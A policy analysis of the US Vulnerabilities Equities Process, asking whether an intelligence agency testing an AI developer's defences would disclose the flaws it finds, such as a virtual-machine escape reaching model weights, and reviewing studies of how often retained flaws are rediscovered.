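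The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, called for a newer route to rapid disclosure. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse with willing companies to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate fixes. The order does not mention the VEP, so it is also unclear whether a flaw that reaches the clearinghouse can still go to the board.

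heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* pointed out that the order does not require public disclosure, and concluded that the NSA and its partners would control the flaws they found. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, complained that the order has nothing on how machine-found flaws reach defenders. That goes too far, because the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the distribution of updates. But a vendor can't write an update until someone tells it about the flaw, and the order does not explain who decides that.

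### Agreements that block or force disclosure

The charter also says that agreements with foreign or private partners, such as non-disclosure agreements, may limit what the government can do with a flaw. Critics noticed this as soon as the charter came out. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked many of the agency's secrets, thought it would let brokers sell the government a flaw on condition that the government never told the vendor, according to International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Grading New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy* compared the charter with a list of proposed reforms. The charter passed for its clear procedure and yearly review, but it does not contain another reform on the list, a ban on non-disclosure agreements with researchers and resellers.

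The developer being tested could itself prevent a flaw from being reported. To protect trade secrets, its lawyers might insist that the testers tell no outsider anything they learn on its network. That term could also stop the NSA from reporting the virtualisation flaw to the company that makes the software. The June executive order already expects similar terms, though for access to models rather than tests of networks. It offers the government early access to advanced models subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements".

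OpenAI and Anthropic reward researchers for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that both companies make these researchers sign broad secrecy agreements, which do not clearly allow them to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. If a developer used similar terms for an NSA test, only that developer might learn of a jailbreak that also worked on other companies' models.

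An agreement could also require disclosure, for example if the NSA promised before the test to report every flaw to both the developer and the vendor. The charter's clause applies to decisions "to disclose or restrict", so an agreement could presumably rule out secrecy as well as disclosure. This inference has two weaknesses. The clause later describes agreements that limit the government's options "for disclosing" a flaw, which suggests that its drafters had secrecy agreements in mind. It also states only that agreements "could" restrict the decision, so it does not clearly oblige the board to honour a promise that the NSA made alone.

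### The classified exceptions

Another clause lets agencies keep some flaws out of review because of partner agreements or "sensitive operations". The details are in Annex C, which is classified. An agency that uses this exception keeps its own record of the flaw and reports the flaw to the chair of the ERB. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excluded. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that agencies "need not introduce certain vulnerabilities to the process at all", Threatpost reported.

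Mozilla (2017), which makes the Firefox browser, was more hopeful. It inferred from the charter and Joyce's remarks that the White House cybersecurity coordinator could veto an exception. The charter's public text contains no such veto, and the coordinator position no longer exists.

Nobody outside government can tell whether a test of an AI developer would count as a sensitive operation. Such a test does not look much like one, because it is authorised, defensive and carried out in the United States. But the exception applies to the flaw, however the agency found it. If another part of the NSA was using the virtualisation flaw to read a foreign ministry's files, that operation might keep the flaw out of review.

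### The virtualisation flaw under these clauses

If the NSA and the developer have no agreement about findings, the flaw enters the VEP, and the developer has no right to hear about it. If the testers had intended from the start to report quickly, they might be able to use the exception for rapid disclosure and tell the vendor that week. The agency's intelligence side would then lose a useful flaw without a chance to argue for keeping it secret, so the NSA's leaders might not let testers use the exception.

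Suppose the team tells the developer about the flaw, and the developer, who is free to talk, emails the vendor. Once the vendor knows, the flaw is "publicly known" under Annex A and no longer meets the threshold for review. The charter binds government staff and contractors, and letting testers in does not obviously make a company either one. The developer's email could therefore end the debate between the agencies. If the NSA wanted to retain the flaw, it would have to keep it from the developer or make the developer promise secrecy. It might, for example, classify the details and brief only employees with security clearances.

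Whether the process covers a finding could also depend on the details of the flaw. If the team escaped from its virtual machine through a documented file-sharing feature that works as designed, the agency could call this misuse of an available feature and never submit it, though the developer's weights would be just as exposed.

Finally, the flaw might be new to the testers but not to the NSA. Agencies tend to tell few people about the flaws they keep, so the team may not know that colleagues found the same one two years ago and that the board let them keep it secret. Since the charter goes by when the government discovered a flaw, not when a particular team did, the agency could treat the finding as an old one already under yearly review, and the developer would have no way of checking.

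### Does the preference for disclosure already settle the matter?

Someone might argue that developers need no special protection because the VEP already favours disclosure. The argument needs four premises:

1. What the testers find will enter the VEP.
2. The board will decide to disclose it.
3. Disclosure will reach the developer.
4. The policy will still apply when the developer needs it.

The disclosure process would cover most previously unknown flaws in commercial products and probably bugs in the developer's own code. It would not cover passwords or misconfigurations, and it is doubtful that it would cover jailbreaks. If the agency already held a flaw before the test, the board has usually reviewed it and decided to keep it secret.

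The second has better support. The charter states that disclosure is clearly in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reported Joyce's claim that the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities". Healey and Daniel add that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous. Still, these are claims by officials and former officials about flaws in general. A flaw that lets a team reach a frontier developer's weights would be unusually serious, which makes it more important to fix but also more valuable to a spy.

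The third premise is false for software the developer bought, because the charter requires the government to tell the vendor about a flaw but doesn't require it to tell the developer. The developer would eventually get the vendor's update, but a warning from the testers might have let it move its weights to safety weeks earlier.

*OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), from New America's Open Technology Institute, warned that any administration could undo the charter "with the stroke of a pen" and called on Congress to write the process into law. Congress has since passed only reporting requirements for the process. A developer that let the NSA test its security because of the current policy could not make the government keep that policy.

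Testers will probably tell the developer about passwords, misconfigured servers and bugs in the developer's own code, since finding such problems for the developer is the point of a test and the agency usually gives up very little by reporting them. But the duty to report would come from the terms of the test, not from the VEP, and the agency would have most reason to resist those terms when the flaw was in a product that its foreign targets also use.

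## Three views on who should test and what they may keep

A developer that cannot rely on the VEP still has to decide whom to let into its network and which flaws those testers may keep secret. It could let an offensive agency test and leave the decision about disclosing each flaw to the VEP. It could admit the agency only under a full-disclosure agreement, in which the testers promise before the test to report every flaw they find to the developer. Or it could reject the agency and use civilian or independent testers.

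Searches found nobody who defends any of these positions at length with AI developers in mind. Most of the relevant writers were arguing in 2016 and 2017 about whether the government should keep software flaws of any kind that it had found or bought for its own purposes. Later writers on protecting AI developers say little about what a government tester may keep. The arguments for trusting the ordinary process and for keeping the NSA out therefore mostly come from that earlier debate, while the argument for a full-disclosure agreement has to be put together almost from scratch.

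### Let the agency test, and let the board decide

The first argument for having an offensive agency do the testing is its skill. Aitel and Tait (2016), in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, think building an exploit that works reliably against modern defences is far harder than finding the flaw. They wrote that almost everyone who can do it works in the intelligence agencies or a few companies, and that more money would not quickly produce more such people. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) described both men as intelligence-agency alumni who had founded security consultancies.

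Aitel and Tait, writing about flaws in general, used this point to argue that agencies should keep exploits that cost so much to build. It also supports inviting the people who build them to test an AI developer's security. A tester who finds a flaw but can't exploit it can't show the developer whether a foreign service could use it to reach the weights.

The same expertise makes a good exploit hard to give up. Aitel and Tait estimate that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a newly found flaw, so early disclosure would take many flaws away just as they became useful. They add that hacking produces fuller intelligence than older methods and puts no informant at risk. They think an agency that lost its exploits would fall back on less reliable methods, including mass collection that threatens the privacy of innocent people. In *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All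 Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*, Ledgett (2017) wrote that exploits protect soldiers in war zones and disrupt terrorist plots, so giving them up "would cost lives". He had been the NSA's deputy director until April 2017.

Disclosure can also expose past operations. Aitel and Tait assume that a careful target records all the traffic on its network. When the vendor fixes a flaw, defenders learn what an attack through that flaw looks like. The target can then search its old recordings, discover when the Americans broke in, and find the software they left behind. This would matter most for a flaw the agency had used before the test, since a newly found flaw has no past operations to expose.

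Aitel raised a different worry about virtualisation software. At a 2016 panel covered in The CyberWire's *The Vulnerabilities Equity Program*, he said a "crappy VMWare escape is right next to a really good one". VMware makes virtualisation software, and an escape is a way of breaking out of a virtual machine. Engineers who fix the poor escape may look at the code around it and also close the good one, which the agency was hoping to use five years later.

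The difficulty also arises with intrusions. Aitel and Tait note that when the NSA learns that a foreign service has broken into an American company, it must decide how much to tell the company. A test team that found traces of a foreign intruder on an AI developer's servers would face the same decision, because a full warning could reveal how the agency recognises that intruder.

Ledgett also rejects the idea that the government is to blame for the harm flaws cause. After the WannaCry and Petya attacks of 2017, which used tools the NSA had allegedly developed, some critics compared the agency's loss of its tools to the loss of cruise missiles. Ledgett answered that the software industry had built the warhead by selling faulty products, and that customers had built the rocket motor by failing to update them. This argument has some force as an answer about blame, but it has less bearing on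 a test, because a developer that invites the agency in only wants to hear about the flaw and isn't accusing the agency of creating it.

The argument depends mostly on how often rivals find the same flaws. Disclosure protects Americans only if an adversary has the flaw or will find it, and Aitel and Tait say there is no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese zero-days overlap with American ones. In *Clickbait policy-making*, Aitel (2016) told critics of the government's "stockpile" that they must say what percentage of it adversaries use. Joyce argued similarly in a 2017 White House statement, *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, that because the United States can't see what its adversaries are discovering, its disclosures are unlikely to fix the flaws they find. But not knowing which flaws a rival holds only makes the overlap uncertain.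 Joyce's conclusion follows only if there are so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one.

In *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy* (2016), Hennessey, a former NSA lawyer, adds another condition. Hennessey points out that intelligence agencies lose something whenever they disclose a flaw, but disclosure brings a gain only if the vendor fixes it. Without a fix, the result is "net harm". Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon assistant secretary for cyber policy, made a similar complaint in *Mythos and National Power*, a ChinaTalk interview about Anthropic's model. He supports the VEP, but finds it disappointing when officials warn a company and the company does not hurry.

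These claims fit together as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a hostile service has the flaw or will find it while it still matters, and *q* the chance that disclosure leads to a fix in time. Let *H* be the harm that the service would do with the flaw, and *V* the value of what the agency would lose by disclosing it, including any damage to past operations. Disclosure is then worthwhile when

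*p* × *q* × *H* > *V*.

Aitel, Tait and Joyce argue that *p* is small, Hennessey and Sulmeyer that *q* can be small, and Ledgett that *V* is large. None of them was considering a case in which *H* includes the theft of a frontier model. If such a theft were a hundred times as bad as losing the intelligence, disclosure would be the better choice whenever *p* × *q* was more than one in a hundred. Keeping such a flaw secret would be the better choice only if overlap were very rare, not just uncommon, or fixes were very unreliable.

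Joyce accepted the ordinary process, but not everyone who supplies these arguments does. Hennessey wanted more openness, thought disclosure was an easy decision in most cases, and suggested that Congress might write the process into law and put duties on vendors too. Aitel and Tait supported the NSA keeping flaws, but not the board's way of deciding which ones. They called the VEP "broken" and thought it inherently harmful to intelligence work because it lets officials without the expertise interfere with offensive teams. They preferred to decide by broad goals, for example by giving the Defense Department first claim on anything commonly used in Iran.

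*The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs*, a Just Security reply to Aitel and Tait, objects that American law has long balanced the government's wish for intelligence against the protection of "U.S. persons", who include companies incorporated in the United States. The NSA presumably does not aim its zero-days at U.S. persons, but they are exposed when a product they use goes unrepaired. The piece cites a flaw used in Stuxnet, the worm that targeted Iranian nuclear facilities, as a case of independent discovery. Just Security later corrected the piece, which had first named the wrong flaw, so the example is thin evidence about how often independent discovery happens.

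The objection to keeping flaws secret is much stronger when the agency finds the flaw during a security test. With an ordinary flaw, officials weigh the benefit of exploiting it abroad against a risk spread over users they don't know. After a test, they know that their own staff reached a particular American company's model weights, and that company has asked to be told how.

Defenders of the ordinary process can reply that the board would take this into account. The board already weighs severity, and even Aitel and Tait would disclose a flaw that was "too dangerous", such as one in software that is common in the United States and rare among its adversaries. Their preference for broad goals might also support disclosure, since a government that could reserve flaws in anything used in Iran for the military could also decide to disclose flaws in anything that guards frontier models. But no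 such rule is public, and the virtualisation flaw is in software that both Americans and foreign governments use. Aitel and Tait admit that the questions become rather subjective in such middling cases. The developer therefore has some reason to hope that the flaw will be fixed, but is not entitled to a fix.

### Let the agency test only if it promises to report everything

Ledgett, like Joyce, called full disclosure "unilateral disarmament". The emptywheel blog post *Rick Ledgett's Straw Malware* (2017) complained that Ledgett treated his opponents as absolutists who wanted the government to disclose everything. A full-disclosure agreement would not disarm the agency, because it would cover only the flaws the agency found while testing one company. The agency could keep what it found or bought elsewhere.

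The case for such an agreement rests on consent. Breaking into a company's network is normally a crime, but a test is different because the developer permits it. The developer gives that permission because it wants to know where its defences fail. A team that reached the weights through a flaw it did not report would be using the permission for something the developer had not agreed to.

This argument holds whatever the value of *p*. Even if no foreign service ever found the virtualisation flaw, the developer would still be making decisions based on a report that left out how the testers got in. It might spend its security budget on the wrong barrier, or assure its customers that the weights were safe. An agency that discovers a flaw through its own laboratory work and says nothing may be doing something wrong, but it has not given anyone a false report.

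One of Hennessey's arguments against binding disclosure rules can be used to support this rule. Congress funds intelligence tools separately from cybersecurity. Hennessey warned that an executive order forcing agencies to hand over research meant for intelligence would in effect move money from one purpose to the other without Congress's approval. But if Congress had paid for a test to protect AI developers, keeping a flaw from that test for intelligence use would in effect move cybersecurity money to intelligence. Aitel and Tait's complaint that disclosure spends taxpayers' money on the security of rich companies also doesn't apply here, because Congress would have funded the test to improve those companies' security.

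Searches found no AI developer, RAND researcher or former official who has publicly demanded a full-disclosure agreement for tests by an offensive agency, though some have discussed related issues. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, advised AI companies to arrange third-party exercises that simulate the attackers they face, according to a RAND newsletter. That advice is about finding weaknesses and doesn't address what a government tester would owe the company afterwards. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief called for the intelligence agencies to identify foreign attempts on AI developers and pass the information on quickly through both classified and open channels. It assumes that the agencies will want to share what they know.

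Anthropic has welcomed government involvement, at least with its models. An Anthropic official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that the company briefed senior US officials on Mythos's offensive and defensive capabilities before releasing it to anyone outside. Zvi's blog post *Claude Mythos #2* quotes the company's view that governments have an "essential role" in assessing and reducing the national security risks of AI models. Neither statement is about letting officials into the company's network.

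Anthropic's handling of flaws in other companies' software may be a better clue to the terms it would want. Under Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The participants at first asked for confidentiality agreements, but Anthropic later loosened these so that key information could reach more people, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that Glasswing was one of the first attempts by a private company to work out its own vulnerabilities equities process. Since Anthropic wants flaws in other companies' products passed on widely, it would presumably want to hear about flaws in its own defences, though this is a guess about an unpublished contract.

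Among former officials, Morgan Adamski seems to come closest to addressing this issue, though her quoted remarks don't concern tests of AI developers. Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command who now works at the consultancy PwC, told Nextgov/FCW in April 2026 that "there's going to be a real equity conversation". A news digest that week called her a former executive director of the NSA and presented the remark as a warning about whether to tell vendors about flaws or keep them for attack. In the original article, though, she was talking about flaws that the United States exploits in an adversary's network, and she said the country would have to be able to defend its own critical infrastructure against the same flaws. It could do that by telling vendors or by quietly protecting the most important networks.

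A full-disclosure agreement gives the agency a reason to test poorly, because it loses useful flaws when its testers succeed. It could leave the flaws it already held out of the test, or send a weaker team and tell it to concentrate on passwords, so that the developer received a complete report of a poor test. Hennessey points out that a binding duty to disclose would also prevent the United States from promising its foreign partners that it would keep jointly developed tools secret. A test agreement would create the same problem on a smaller scale, so the team might have to leave out any tool it shared with GCHQ.

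Supporters of the agreement can answer that the developer is borrowing the team's skill rather than the agency's stock of flaws. Aitel and Tait argue that the rare thing is the ability to build working exploits, and a team can apply that ability to whatever it finds during the test. The developer could also make up for some of what the agency held back by giving the team control of one server, as though an unknown flaw had let them in, and seeing how much further they got. That would not reveal the flaw, but it would show whether a single flaw was enough to reach the weights.

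The agency would also lose less if it could easily replace a flaw. Schwartz and Knake (2016), in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*, wanted more funding so that the government could keep developing new tools while quickly disclosing those it no longer needed. Hennessey doubted that replacements would be ready when needed. AI may have weakened her objection. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, reports that the NSA has used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's software. If the agency can use such models to replace a lost flaw within weeks, it would lose little under an agreement. But vendors are using the same models to repair their products, which could eventually make the remaining flaws scarcer and more valuable.

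### Give the work to somebody else

If the agency's testers leave the virtualisation flaw out of their report, the developer can't tell that they found it, so a promise to report everything gives the developer little assurance. This is the main reason some people prefer civilian or independent testers. They think an agency that benefits from security flaws can't be trusted to report them.

This view doesn't assume that the testers are liars. An agency with a use for flaws can lean towards secrecy in choosing which products to examine, judging how severe a finding is, and deciding how long to study a flaw before writing it up, and an honest official could defend any of these decisions.

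Schneier made the broadest version of the case in his 2015 essay on Schneier on Security. He thinks defence matters more than attack and that the government should get almost every flaw fixed. In his book *Data and Goliath* he had proposed splitting the NSA into one organisation for foreign espionage and another for cyberdefence, but by the time he wrote the essay he no longer thought this would be enough. Hackers had just published the internal files of Hacking Team, a company that sold spying software to governments, including repressive ones. Schneier assumed that the NSA had broken into the company years earlier, learned which flaws its products used, and left them unfixed. He argued that a separate espionage agency would still learn about such flaws and would not pass them on to the defenders while the country put surveillance first.

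Schneier offers no evidence that the NSA got into Hacking Team, so the episode proves little about the agency's conduct. His reasoning about the split doesn't depend on that episode, but it creates a problem for others on his side. Civilian testers would have no reason to hide what they found, but the spies would keep the flaws they already knew about to themselves, so the developer would get an honest report from people who knew less.

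Schwartz and Knake, both former White House directors for cybersecurity policy, complained more narrowly that the NSA's two missions throw "into question whether [it] can serve as a neutral manager of the process", as The Intercept quoted them. They wanted the Department of Homeland Security to take over, a proposal that CyberScoop reported as controversial. Schneier (2016), in *Report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, noted that he had repeatedly recommended their main aims of transparency, oversight and accountability. In The Cipher Brief's interview *Who Decides When to Tell a Company It Is Vulnerable*, Schwartz again asked for a secretariat with more public accountability than the NSA.

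*It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Gaudion, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. Gaudion, who teaches law at Penn State, concedes that the NSA has the staff and resources to run the secretariat, but she would give the job to CISA. She thinks the NSA's origins in defence and intelligence make companies distrust it and suspect it of favouring secrecy, and that its retention of the EternalBlue flaw made this suspicion worse. She describes a perception of bias and does not claim to show that the NSA's handling of the secretariat has changed any decision.

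All of these critics were writing about flaws in general. Schwartz, Knake and Gaudion were also discussing who should administer the VEP, and their reforms would have let the government keep some flaws. But their argument that the NSA is too conflicted to run the VEP's secretariat seems even stronger when applied to a test. The secretariat has no vote, and the other departments on the board can watch what it does. A test team, by contrast, decides what goes into the report that everyone else relies on, and outsiders may have no independent record of what it found.

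Gaudion's point about distrust also matters in practice, because a test works best if the company shows the team how its network fits together, and a company that distrusts the team will show it less. Searches found no public critic of the NSA as a tester of AI developers' networks, but Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, shows how distrust could arise. Anthropic refused to ease its restrictions on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nextgov/FCW reported that the department then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and that Anthropic challenged this in court. The NSA was still using Mythos in April 2026, according to Axios. A company's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to let one part of a department search its servers while the company was fighting that department in court.

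RAND researchers examined seven security compliance regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the overseers included both federal agencies and industry consortia. This makes civilian oversight of AI developers look ordinary. But checking whether a company meets a standard is easier than imitating a foreign intelligence service, so the comparison is a better argument for letting civilians inspect AI developers than for having them simulate attacks.

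Hennessey objected to Schwartz and Knake's proposal to move the secretariat to Homeland Security. She argued that a move that left decisions unchanged would give the public false assurance, while one that changed them would do so in the close cases, where she thought the NSA, the FBI and the Defense Department had deeper expertise and more complex interests to balance. Civilian testing of AI developers faces a similar problem. A civilian body that borrowed hackers from the NSA might also bring in the agency's conflict of interest. Without them, it might miss flaws that a foreign service would find, and its clean report would then falsely reassure the developer.

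Advocates of civilian testing can reply that people outside the agencies have the skill too. Aitel and Tait themselves place some of it in private companies, many of whose staff trained in intelligence. Tait has worked at GCHQ, several private security firms and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days. CAISI showed in its test of ChatGPT Agent that civilian testers can also find unknown flaws. Former intelligence staff may use slightly dated methods, but a developer might still prefer their tests if it can trust the results.

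Private testers can have the same conflict. Aitel and Tait say that the vast majority of companies selling flaws and exploits are "closely aligned with the mission" of the government. A testing firm that also sold exploits to the NSA would have a buyer for any flaw it kept from the developer. Before hiring any tester, public or private, a developer would need to know whether the tester or its customers had a use for unrepaired flaws.

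### Four questions that divide the views

Evidence cannot settle whether consenting to a test gives a developer a right to everything the testers find. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on four questions of fact.

1. **How likely is rediscovery?** Rediscovery is the independent finding, by someone else, of a flaw that an agency already holds. If it is very rare, keeping the virtualisation flaw adds little to the developer's danger, though the test report would still mislead. If it is common, the case for leaving such flaws to the ordinary process loses its main support.
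2. **Have offensive agencies passed on the flaws they found?** A good record would make a promise of full disclosure easier to believe. A bad one would strengthen the case for civilian testers.
3. **Could the agency use its access for collection, the gathering of intelligence?** A full-disclosure agreement would not prevent this, because it covers only flaws.
4. **Can anyone enforce safeguards on the testers?** If an outsider could check what the team found and what it took away, the developer could use the agency's skill without relying on its good faith. Otherwise the developer must choose between expert testers with a stake in the result and disinterested testers who may be less able.

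## How likely others are to find a retained flaw

Outsiders can't directly check how often rivals find the same flaws, because that would require comparing the NSA's secret stock with those of its Russian and Chinese counterparts, so researchers have used substitutes. The two best-known studies, both from 2017, seem to disagree, with one putting rediscovery at about 6 percent a year and the other at roughly twice that or more.

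### Two measurements from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined 207 exploits from a private group of exploit developers, covering 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart considered the collection fairly typical of what a sophisticated state might hold. They searched for signs that outsiders had since found and published the flaws behind these exploits. They calculated that an owner who removed the published flaws once a year would discard a median of 5.76 percent of its collection each time, or 0.87 percent if it did so every 90 days. Over the 14 years, about 40 percent of the exploits lost their secrecy, though this seems to include eight whose flaws the group published itself.

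Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw stays secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group finds it. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They looked for features that distinguished the long-lived flaws and found none, although their sample may have been too small to reveal any. The Intercept (2017) added that vendors fixed severe flaws no sooner than minor ones, and that flaws in widely available programs lasted as long as the rest. This makes the Equities Review Board's job harder, because it is supposed to consider how likely attackers are to find each particular flaw.

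Five of the group's exploits worked against virtualisation software, the type of software that contained the flaw in the earlier example. Outsiders had found one of the five, and the group had published another itself. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often outsiders find such flaws.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used bug reports to count how often two different parties reported the same flaw to a product's maker. They looked mainly at flaws rated high or critical in severity. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7 percent) had more than one finder. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for the Android phone system. It was 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, but that sample had only 57 flaws.

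Older accounts of this study give higher numbers. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported 15 to 20 percent, the figure from the first version in July 2017. Herr and his co-authors then discovered that many of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. They removed these and published the lower figures in October. In the July version they had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that calculation from the revision because nobody outside government knows how the flaws an agency keeps differ from other flaws.

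### Why the results differ

Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one private group already had. Herr and his co-authors counted flaws found by any two parties, one of which could be the vendor. If Google's staff find a flaw that the NSA is keeping, the agency will probably lose its access, but nobody gains a way to attack an AI developer.

The two studies also looked at different kinds of flaws. Every item in the RAND collection was a working exploit, whereas some of the reported bugs may have been of little use to an attacker. Harder flaws probably have fewer finders. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for bug reports, told Herr's team that 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1 percent in the next tier down.

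Another difference is that Herr's team could observe duplicates only between the first report and the fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw again once the vendor has published an update. Their figures therefore cover a period often much shorter than a year, and they would probably have been higher if reporting had continued. Some finders also go unrecorded. Two teams discovered Heartbleed within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's own records credit only one.

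The gap between RAND's 5.76 percent and Herr's overall figure is smaller than it looks. RAND's model assumes that flaws become public at a constant rate, so its average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13 percent become public each year. That is more than double the 5.76 percent and close to Herr's figure. Ablon and Bogart based the average life on 127 exploits. They left out flaws that had vanished when vendors rewrote their code and flaws in products that vendors had abandoned, which makes the average life look shorter. The 5.76 percent is the median of yearly results that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. Both rates come from the same data, so quoting only the lower one is selective.

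Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted Matt Tait, a critic of the VEP, praising the RAND study for bringing "cold hard data" to a debate full of assertions. The study did provide data, but neither team measured how often a hostile intelligence service finds a flaw that an American agency is keeping, which is what a tested AI developer most needs to know. Such services don't report the flaws they find. The only direct glimpse came from a leak of NSA tools. Herr's team noted that outsiders had already found and fixed one of five serious flaws in the leak, but warned against treating this 20 percent as a rate, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock had leaked.

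### How a yearly rate adds up

A small yearly chance grows if an agency keeps a flaw for several years. Let *r* be the chance that someone finds the flaw in any one year. The chance that nobody finds it in a year is 1 − *r*, and the chance that nobody finds it in *t* years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *t* times. The chance that somebody does is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Yearly rate | Source of the rate | Found within two years | Found within five years |
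|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | Ablon and Bogart, median for one year | 11% | 26% |
| 13% | Implied by their average life, and close to the overall rate of Herr and colleagues | 24% | 50% |
| 22% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 39% | 71% |
| 50% | Invented, for illustration | 75% | 97% |

The formula applies the same chance of rediscovery to every year, which is only roughly right. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60 percent of duplicate reports arrived within a month of the first. If hostile services follow the same pattern, much of the danger falls in the first weeks, when the ten agencies may still be discussing the flaw. But some of this early bunching occurs because reports stop when the vendor issues a fix.

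The chance that a foreign service has found a retained flaw grows each year despite the board's yearly reviews, because a service that finds the flaw keeps quiet. At a rate of 5.8 percent a year, the chance reaches 26 percent after five years, and an official who thinks about each year separately will miss this. Only the coming year's risk would matter if every rediscovery became public, because the board would then know at each review that the flaw was still secret.

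Drawing on the higher figures in the first version, Trey Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was so common, agencies should keep fewer flaws or subject them to "more aggressive scrutiny". The revised figures support the same conclusion somewhat less strongly.

### What AI has changed

Both studies describe a period when people found flaws mostly by reading code or feeding programs random data. AI models now search for flaws too, and the best-documented example is Anthropic's Mythos. In Anthropic's own report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable" at computer security.

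According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, Mythos found a flaw that closely resembles the virtualisation flaw. It is in a program that runs virtual machines, and it lets someone inside a virtual machine write to the memory of a process on the host server. That is a common first step towards controlling the server, though it does not always lead to control. Anthropic withheld the product's name because the vendor had not yet fixed the flaw. If the NSA had been keeping this flaw secret, at least one other party would now have found it.

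The totals are harder to interpret, because people have checked only some of the findings. Anthropic first reported on 198 findings that its contractors had reviewed, and the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. Tom's Hardware objected that the company had extrapolated from those 198 reviews to a claim of thousands of severe flaws. It also pointed to a separate test on more than 7,000 open-source packages, in which Mythos caused crashes in about 600 but found only ten severe flaws.

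Later figures were checked more thoroughly. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Outside security firms, and in part Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws and confirmed 62.4 percent, or roughly 1,100, as high or critical. If the rest are of similar quality, the 6,202 would still include nearly 4,000 serious flaws.

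Project Glasswing's partners also reported large numbers of flaws in their own products. VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* puts their combined total after a month at over 10,000, a figure that comes from Anthropic. It also reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox after a first evaluation with Mythos. Herr's entire Firefox sample for 2012 to 2016 contained 472 flaws, but it included only serious ones, and Mozilla's 271 may include minor ones.

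These figures count discoveries. They don't measure how often two searchers find the same flaw, so they cannot replace the 5.8 or 12.7 percent, but they make it doubtful that rates from before 2017 still hold.

One reading is that others will find retained flaws sooner. More searching makes any given flaw more likely to be found, and similar tools may lead searchers to the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggested that overlap in their data was low partly because private exploit developers and public bug hunters worked differently. That difference shrinks if vendors, criminals and intelligence agencies, including the NSA with Mythos, run similar models over the same code. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) reproduced the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who writes that the United States and China both now have AI systems that can find flaws. She wants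 vendors and governments to speed up repairs before adversaries exploit what these systems find.

The other reading is that new flaws are now so plentiful that an agency loses little by disclosing one. But disclosure may then also be less useful. Ablon and Bogart pointed out that if another flaw usually exists, people gain only modest protection when a vendor fixes one. A foreign service that loses the virtualisation flaw could use its own model to find a replacement.

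Both readings may be right, and both reduce what an agency gives up by disclosing. A flaw is worth less to the agency if it will soon stop being usable or is easy to replace. The conclusion would change if the models were only clearing a backlog of easy mistakes. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's post, predicted that this would happen and that discoveries would fall to a much lower rate once vendors had fixed those mistakes. The difficult flaws that agencies value most would then last longest. The virtual machine flaw is some evidence against his prediction, because programmers had written that product in a language designed to prevent memory errors, and the mistake was in one of the few places where they had to turn the protection off.

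The effect of rediscovery also depends on who finds the flaw, which a single rediscovery rate doesn't show. Rediscovery will mostly protect AI developers if vendors get the best models first and repair their products quickly, but it will mostly endanger them if hostile services get comparable models before vendors have caught up.

### Flaws found by imitating a state attacker

A flaw found in a realistic security test could be more likely to be rediscovered than either study suggests. The testers try to act like a foreign service that wants the company's model weights, so they study the same software and look for the same ways in. If they do this well, they will tend to find the same flaws a real attacker would.

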